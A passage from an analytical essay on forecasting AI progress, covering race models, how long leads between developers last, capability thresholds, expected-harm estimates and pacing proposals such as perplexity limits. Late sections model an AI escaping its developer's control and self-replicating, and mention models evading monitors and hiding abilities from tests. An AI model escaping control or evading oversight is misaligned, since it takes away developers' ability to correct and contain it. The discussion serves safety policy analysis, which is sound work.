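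Adding these as prerequisites would improve the tree, and might let it capture a sudden jump that a smooth adoption curve misses. In Demirer and colleagues' model, multiplying every input except the final stage's human effort by ten raises output by 59%, while multiplying every input by ten raises it tenfold. Years of modest effects could therefore end in a large jump when AI removes the last bottleneck, which would be the last unmet prerequisite in the tree. But the date of the jump would depend on the slowest part of the process, which may have little to do with the ability that attracted attention. Different firms would also reach it at different times, making the change more gradual across the economy.

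Ignoring the lag causes little error when it is short compared with the time between steps or the period a forecast covers. In the Bass example, 96% of the eventual users would have adopted after fifteen years but only 6% after two, so a forecaster could ignore the lag over fifteen years but not over two.

Lags should be shortest when few people have to change what they do and they can check the results quickly. AI companies are the clearest case because their researchers can use a new model before its release, already work in software, and don't need customers or regulators to adapt first. In 2026, METR could detect faster progress at Anthropic while the effect of coding tools on new apps was still hard to see in what people used. Someone who wants to misuse an ability may not have to wait for wide adoption either. Combining an ability and its effect in one node might therefore misdate the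 effect on AI research by only months but the effect on hospitals by decades.

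## How much does the first developer to reach an ability gain?

New abilities also spread among developers, usually much faster than they reach hospitals or factories. How long a developer has an ability to itself depends on how quickly others can copy or rediscover it. On a tech tree, by contrast, rivals get nothing from a step until they complete it themselves. In models of races, the way the finish is represented often determines in advance how much the first developer gains.

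### Prizes, stages and steps

In 1979, the economist Glenn Loury modeled a patent race in which several firms work on the same invention, each with a constant chance of success per year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, even if another firm would have finished a week later, because Loury assumes a patent that shuts the others out. If two firms succeed at rates $h_1$ and $h_2$, firm 1 wins with probability $h_1/(h_1+h_2)$. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4 a year, the firm with the higher rate wins 56% of the time.

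In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a race with many stages and no luck. If two firms value the prize equally and one is slightly closer to the finish, the firm behind gives up, because it knows its rival would spend whatever it takes to stay ahead and competing would only waste money. The leader can then finish at its own pace. When Harris and Vickers added luck in a 1987 paper, the firm behind had a reason to keep trying, though the leader generally tried harder.

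Vickers and Harris later worked with Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on a "step-by-step" model (2001) that has no final prize. Firms sell products throughout, and their profits depend on how far ahead or behind they are. A follower must catch up with the leader before it can overtake, but it can catch up partly by copying. Firms therefore gain and lose leads over time, and they often innovate hardest when neither is ahead.

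AI companies so far look most like the firms in the step-by-step model, since they sell every generation of their AI systems and none has won a final prize. People who expect one company to build superintelligence and take control think this will become a race for a final prize.

### A race with one finish line

The best-known race model in AI safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus $s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team wins safely. The number $e$, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

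Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the other team can win only by choosing a level below $s-\Delta$. Winning would then pay it almost $s-\Delta$, while losing pays $(1-e)s$. It will cut its safety to win whenever the first amount is larger, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

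With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

Much of this result comes from the model's assumption that the race has a single finish line. If the losing team would have an equally good AI a few months later, it would lose much less by coming second, which means a lower enmity, $e$, in the formula. Teams then have less reason to cut corners. With $e = 0.25$ and the same lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20%. But the model also stops once somebody has won, so only one team can cause a disaster. If the others carry on, each adds its own risk, as in the ties at the end of Intelligence Rising.

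### Two turns or four months

The tree and the trend imply very different lengths for a lead. Suppose that a leader on a tech tree has just completed a step and its rival has a 50% chance of completing it each turn. On average, the leader will have the ability for two turns while the rival has none of it. If a turn lasts two years, as in Intelligence Rising, that is four years. There is a one in sixteen chance that the rival will still not have completed the step after four turns.

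On a trend, a lead is a distance that the follower can cover. A five-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at the recent pace of 14 points a year, is worth

$$\frac{5}{14} \times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

During those months, the rival has a slightly worse version of the same ability. At the pace of non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, the rival would have needed ten months to close the same gap.

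### How far ahead are the leaders?

The gaps between top developers are about this size. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale. The best scores were rising by 0.55 units a year, so all ten were within about four and a half months. By mid-August 2026, Epoch AI's scores for each developer's best public model were as follows:

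| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

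Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The record holder has also changed five times since September 2024. Google took the record from OpenAI in March 2025 and held it for 16 days, then took it from OpenAI again in November and held it for 23.

Many of the followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the best of these an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. These two figures don't match, because 8 points at 14 points a year is almost seven months. The four-month figure favors the followers because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be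 higher, the gap grew to six months.

Gaps also look larger on private tests, which developers can't see in advance. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* puts open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public tests. More recent gaps for particular skills fall in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6–7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos.

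Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every record-setting model in that period came from the United States. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine benchmarks, two of them private. Epoch AI's scores give a similar lag, since GPT-5 had passed V4 Pro's score eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out in April 2026. But Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model released the same week, scored less than two points higher and was only five months behind. The best score had hardly moved in the autumn of 2025, so a small difference in ability made a large difference in the lag.

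Other reports make the gap sound much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%, even though American companies attracted 23 times as much private investment. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of about 3% in October. A percentage gap doesn't measure how many months one developer is behind another. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, a model one unit more capable than another might score 73% against 50% on a hard test but 98% against 95% on an easy one.

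The gap also depends on the task. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI estimated K3's cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so that result is less certain than the others.

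### Four months after o1

OpenAI's o1 is a good test of how much the first developer gains because it introduced both a new method and a new kind of product. The first two versions came out on September 12, 2024. OpenAI said that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full written reasoning from users.

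DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, just over four months later. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, above both September models and three points below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December. Epoch AI's table also lists a Google reasoning model dated one day after R1. Anthropic followed in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came within a point of o1. OpenAI had held first place for six and a half months when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on March 31. OpenAI regained it in April with o3.

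R1 probably also took much less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates its training compute at $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, against a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. The same essay suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success convinces the others that something is possible and worth a serious effort. Learning that an ability is possible may be a large part of the work of developing it, and OpenAI showed other laboratories that it was possible by launching o1. A tech tree leaves out this part of the work because everybody can already see the next node.

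Moonshot, another quick follower, described its method in the same week that DeepSeek published the R1 paper. It had also trained its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, mainly by rewarding correct answers, without an elaborate search through partial solutions. The two Chinese companies had arrived at similar methods at nearly the same time, though o1 had prompted both.

Reasoning may have been unusually easy to copy, since the basic ideas were already public and the method was fairly simple. But harder methods can also spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months using limited public information.

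SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* generalizes from cases like this. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Progress in this account comes in steps, as in a tech tree, but no laboratory keeps an advance to itself for good.

### How an advance gets out

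Publication is the simplest way for an advance to spread. Google published the transformer, and DeepSeek published its recipe for R1. Leading companies now publish less about their best methods, but they still read what everyone else publishes, so they benefit from openness too.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI notes that some have gone from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but more may move the other way. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

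Distillation, as the term is loosely used in AI, means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek distilled R1, which scored 80% on a mathematics competition, into smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold but not tenfold, and it can't put the follower ahead. But it breaks the rules of the tree, because the follower gets much of an ability without first completing the steps that led to it.

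Theft can transfer methods or a finished model. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Someone who stole a model's parameters would have all its abilities at once, but wouldn't necessarily know how to build the next one.

Finally, a rival may make the same discovery independently. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They took this as evidence that inventions become almost inevitable once the necessary parts exist. That fits the idea of the adjacent possible, since people with the same components can reach the same combinations.

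A list like theirs doesn't show how common simultaneous invention is, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. Suppose the number of people who independently make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events, with an average of 1. Then 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. Of the discoveries that are made, about 42% have more than one discoverer. With an average of 2, that share rises to 69%. So when many well-funded teams pursue the same goal, we should expect them to duplicate each other's work often.

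But many of the pairs on historical lists are years apart, which would be a very long lead in AI. The fluid-flow results of 2026 are more relevant, because the two groups' proofs came within weeks of each other.

### Why the next lead might last

The best argument for a lasting lead starts with compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Large developers use most of their compute for experiments, so those with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions, like the transformer, also help more at larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, and a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That comparison covers only two data centers, but export controls make it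 hard for Chinese companies to close the gap. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of those controls and a crackdown on distillation.

A leader can also keep its best model to itself, which prevents distillation and hides the size of the lead. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the model scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months before. That was roughly six months of progress at the old rate, though Anthropic's fitted trend implies more than eight months. Anthropic credited the gain to human research but said the details were too sensitive to publish.

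We can roughly estimate how long rivals took to match Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's scale and 155 on Epoch AI's, so Mythos Preview's 161 on Anthropic's scale might correspond to 163 on Epoch's. Sixteen days after Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 on Epoch's scale. That was far too soon for OpenAI to have copied anything, so it had presumably made similar progress independently. But no other company's public model had passed 163 by mid-August. The conversion uses scores read off a chart, and a difference of one or two points is within the error bars. Even so, a large secret advance doesn't seem to have put Anthropic far ahead of its closest rival.

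Research automation is the most important reason to think the future could be different. If a leader's models do much of its research, being ahead helps it get further ahead. Let $G$ be the leader's advantage in points. Suppose that more compute gains it $\delta$ points a year on the follower, that better AI researchers add $rG$, and that copying lets the follower close a share $k$ of the gap per year. Then

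$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \delta + (r - k)\,G$$

If $r$ is less than $k$, the gap settles at $\delta/(k-r)$. With invented values of $\delta = 4$, $k = 0.8$ and $r = 0$, it settles at 5 points, which would look like the steady lag in the data. If secrecy halves $k$, or automation raises $r$ to 0.4, it settles at 10 points. If $r$ exceeds $k$, the gap grows without limit. The disagreement about lasting leads is largely about whether $k$ or $r$ will be larger. Nobody has measured either, but the modest gaps since 2023 suggest that the copying rate, $k$, has been larger so far.

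Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months could give a developer that advantage, even if the gap in months never grew. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes four months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, so a rival four months behind on the same path would have only the researcher when OpenBrain had superintelligence.

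That requires the leader to turn its models' abilities into power over the rest of the world within those months. Superintelligent software might find ways to do this that no earlier technology offered, but factories, armies and governments have so far changed much more slowly than AI laboratories. It also requires rivals to stay months behind, and OpenAI's response to Mythos Preview suggests the closest one might be only weeks behind.

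### Signs that leads are widening

A lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which can miss a widening lead. Suppose the leader gains 28 points a year, the follower gains 14, and they are 7 points apart. The leader passed the follower's present level three months ago, but the follower will need six months to reach the leader's present level. If Anthropic really has doubled its pace while others haven't, the lag measured this way could stay small even as its lead grows.

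Score gaps are therefore a useful check, especially when measured on private tests with the same method each time. Estimates of the lag in months have so far moved in opposite directions. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute's estimate fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months.

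More direct evidence would be rivals taking much longer than four months to reproduce the next advance like o1, or one developer keeping the record. Comparing companies' internal models would be better still, though outsiders can rarely do it, because a leader's unreleased models could get further ahead while the public ones stayed close.

Anyone can check the open-weight gap, though. Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026. If the gap is still four to seven months, an open-weight model should match its score between March and June 2027. If none has by the end of 2027, the gap has widened.

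## When do the risks of a new ability arise?

The largest AI companies manage the risks of new abilities with policies that work rather like a tech tree. A company sets a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards under its policy. It then tests each new model, and if a model reaches the threshold, the company can't proceed with it until the safeguards are ready. On this view, a risk arises when a model reaches the threshold. But the expected harm depends on the model's abilities, the number of people using it and the quality of defenses, all of which can change by degrees.

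### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A typical threshold is that a model could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, describes one way to test for this. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The difference is the model's "uplift". Even if the testers find that 10% of novices succeed alone and 25% succeed with the model, someone still has to decide how much uplift makes the risk intolerable.

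The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

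Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version (September 2025) added one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. DeepMind runs early-warning tests, which should detect when a model is approaching a level before it gets there.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version (February 2026) loosened that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks every developer should do, and it commits the company to regular reports on the overall risk from its models. These changes move the policy partway from a list of thresholds toward an estimate of expected harm.

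Some thresholds are explicitly cutoffs on a continuous scale. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement becomes Critical when AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Cutting the time to a quarter would not meet this definition, though it would be almost as alarming.

### When Anthropic couldn't tell

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They included filters that block help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold that would require these safeguards, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

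Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. The measured ratio was below both figures, but not by enough for such a small trial to show whether the true ratio was too.

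In *Civilization*, the program always knows which technologies a player has. A developer has only noisy tests, so it has to decide how sure it needs to be. Let $q$ be the chance that a model has passed the threshold, $c$ the cost of the safeguards, and $L$ the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having when

$$qL > c$$

If $L$ is a hundred times $c$, this holds once $q$ exceeds 1%, long before anyone could show that the model was dangerous. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

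This reasoning helps only while tests can still show that $q$ is low. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify their releases partly by putting an upper bound on the risk. Failing a test provides such a bound, because a model that fails at the easier parts of an attack presumably can't carry out the whole attack. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes the bound. The essay suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet. That could work well in mathematics, but it is hard to imagine doing it responsibly for weapons.

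### Expected harm

The alternative to a threshold is to estimate how much harm to expect from a model over a year. A simple version is

$$H = N \cdot a \cdot p \cdot (1-d) \cdot v$$

Here $N$ is the number of people with access who want to misuse the model, and $a$ is how many times a year each of them tries. An attempt would succeed with probability $p$ if nobody stopped it. Defenses stop a share $d$ of the attempts that would have succeeded, and $v$ is the average damage from an attempt that still succeeds.

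Suppose that the chance of success per attempt rises from 1% to 10% while the number of people trying grows from 10 to 1,000. Each tries once a year, and there are no defenses. If both numbers grow at a steady percentage rate over three years, the results are as follows:

| Year | People trying | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 46 | 2.2% | 1 |
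| 2 | 215 | 4.6% | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The expected number of successes rises a thousandfold without any unlock. A factor of ten comes from the model becoming more helpful, and a test of uplift measures only this factor. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from more people trying.

If a policy set its threshold at a 5% chance of success, the model would cross it shortly after the end of the second year. By then we should expect about five successful attacks, with more coming at a rate of 12.5 a year. With a threshold of 2%, we should expect only 0.3 successful attacks before the crossing. Only the threshold differs between the two cases, so the policy's usefulness depends heavily on that choice.

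Risk depends on defenses as much as on ability. In the third year, stopping 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed cuts the number of successful attacks from 100 to 10, and stopping 99% cuts it to 1. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In the formula, developers can change $d$ even when they can't lower $p$.

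Some abilities also improve the defenses directly. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps attackers break in, but it also helps the software's owners find and fix the same flaws. Whether the risk rises or falls depends partly on who gets the model first and how quickly the owners can install the fixes.

The formula's main weakness is that most of its inputs are unknown. Attempts to cause mass casualties are so rare that $N$ and $a$ are close to guesses, and a tenfold error in each can make the answer wrong by a factor of a hundred. The inputs also affect one another, because more people will probably try something once they hear that it works. A company that wanted to release a model could choose optimistic values and report a small expected harm, which is harder to do with a test that has a fixed passing score.

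### Harm before, at and after the threshold

A model that gives partial help can cause harm before it reaches a threshold. A threshold based on how much a model helps novices is a poor measure of how much it helps a trained biologist who is stuck on one step. Raising the biologist's chance of success from 20% to 30% adds as much expected harm per attempt as raising a novice's chance from zero to 10%, but a test on novices might not detect the biologist's increase.

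Risks arise most like unlocks in a tech tree when a developer releases a model it had kept to itself. The ability may have grown gradually over months of training, but the number of people with access jumps in a day. The unlock is the company's decision to release the model. Other risks can arise before release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a company can use one to speed up its own research, which is why OpenAI's Critical level applies during development.

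Harm can also come months after a model first crosses the threshold. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train its safeguards away, and the developer can't withdraw it. If every leading company had perfect safeguards but open developers released a model with the same ability half a year later without any, the safeguards would delay the risk by half a year. That delay would still be very useful if software companies and health agencies used it to prepare. People who want to misuse a model may also take a while to learn how, just as ordinary users do.

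In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A tech tree would have one node for both because the ability is the same, but the formula gives a different answer for each.

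Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general version has a million users, that one in 10,000 of them tries to misuse it once a year, and that attempts succeed 10% of the time without safeguards. That makes ten successes a year. Safeguards that stop 95% of them reduce this to 0.5. If the restricted version has 5,000 users, no safeguards and the same share of bad actors, we should expect 0.05 successes a year. Vetting applicants should lower this number further by reducing the share of bad actors. The restricted version is therefore safer in this example, even though each attempt with it is twenty times as likely to succeed. It would become riskier than the general version if someone stole it and released it to the public.

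### Why rules have steps anyway

A car becomes more dangerous with every extra mile per hour, but the law still sets a speed limit, because drivers and police need to know what counts as speeding. Capability thresholds are useful for the same reason. Without one, a company under commercial pressure can always argue that the next model is only slightly riskier than the last, and each time it may be right. A threshold also lets engineers know which safeguards to start building, and outsiders can check whether the company kept its promise. The drawback is that people argue about tiny differences near the threshold, as they did over whether Anthropic's speedup was 1.97 or 2.

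Lawmakers have often used training compute as the trigger for regulation, since it is much easier to measure than dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumed that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and California's SB 53 (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws largely assume that developers get more advanced abilities through larger pretraining, so a fixed cutoff could miss reasoning models.

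He seems to have been right. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. A compute threshold is a clear trigger, but it is of little use if compute no longer tracks the risk.

Some harms may really have a threshold, even if the ability behind them grows smoothly. Imagine an AI system that escapes its developer's control and copies itself onto other computers. Suppose each copy makes $R$ more copies on average before someone shuts it down. As long as $R$ is below 1, the expected total, counting the original, is

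$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

The total is 2 copies when $R = 0.5$, 10 when $R = 0.9$, and 100 when $R = 0.99$. When $R$ is above 1, the copies can keep multiplying until they run out of computers. Epidemics have the same threshold, and so does the feedback loop in AI research, where progress explodes only if the product of Davidson's three factors is greater than 1.

This is the best argument for treating some risks as steps. But where the step falls depends on defenders as well as the model. If defenders find and shut down copies twice as fast, $R$ falls by about half, which can bring it from above 1 to below 1. A capability threshold for such a risk should be well below the point where $R$ reaches 1, since nobody will know exactly where that point is.

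### Should developers agree to limit pretraining loss?

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed rules based on continuous measures of progress. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had already written in a September essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed a way to slow down together.

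Perplexity, which equals $e^{\text{loss}}$, is another way to express pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and wouldn't cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

Pachocki thinks most AI methods only use an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so he wants a measure of how good that prediction is. A limit based on that measure would also cover better training methods, which a limit on compute does not. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's loss is now falling about seven times as fast as it did before 2026, which makes covering those methods more important.

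The proposal replaces an ability that is hard to define with a number that is easy to measure, but the rule still depends on a threshold. It also needs a second threshold, since developers would have to decide when their monitoring was good enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reaction in which Yudkowsky points out that nobody knows which abilities come with which perplexity. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say where the limits should go.

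In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that pretraining loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning and can therefore rank models in the wrong order. According to Faisal, GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and o3 about 0.90, but on Anthropic's version of the ECI, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit at 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives only a lower bound on its abilities, while a safety rule needs an upper bound.

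Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing one, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one. Some legitimate changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens, also alter the score, which makes companies hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this with a shared set of test text, but they note that Pachocki didn't name anyone to enforce the limits.

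Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. A Chinese report on the exchange, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could then slow the growth of ability but make each model more dangerous at a given level of ability.

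Larsen and colleagues raise another problem, which they call overhang. Companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using. Once the limit was lifted, loss could fall several times faster than normal while they caught up, as it may have done at OpenAI in 2026. A rule meant to slow progress could therefore create the sort of jump that a tech tree depicts. To prevent this, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods.

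They support the proposal anyway. They think an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the delay, and that companies could improve a flawed standard after adopting it. They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore need other limits too.

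Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures relate to the danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to obtain reliably. The ECI has error bars of two or three points, and a model good at evading monitors might also be good at hiding that ability from a test.

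Anthropic also acted on its own in late November, when it postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, so he regards thresholds and a slower pace as complements. At Anthropic's recent pace of 22 points a year on the ECI, six weeks of progress is about 2.5 points, roughly the uncertainty in a single score.

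Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. This will hardly slow progress. If a new model would raise the pace of research from 2 times the old rate to 2.2 times, waiting two weeks loses 0.2 × 14, or about three days of research at the old rate. The wait is more useful for testing, since it gives staff a fixed two weeks to find problems before the model affects later ones.
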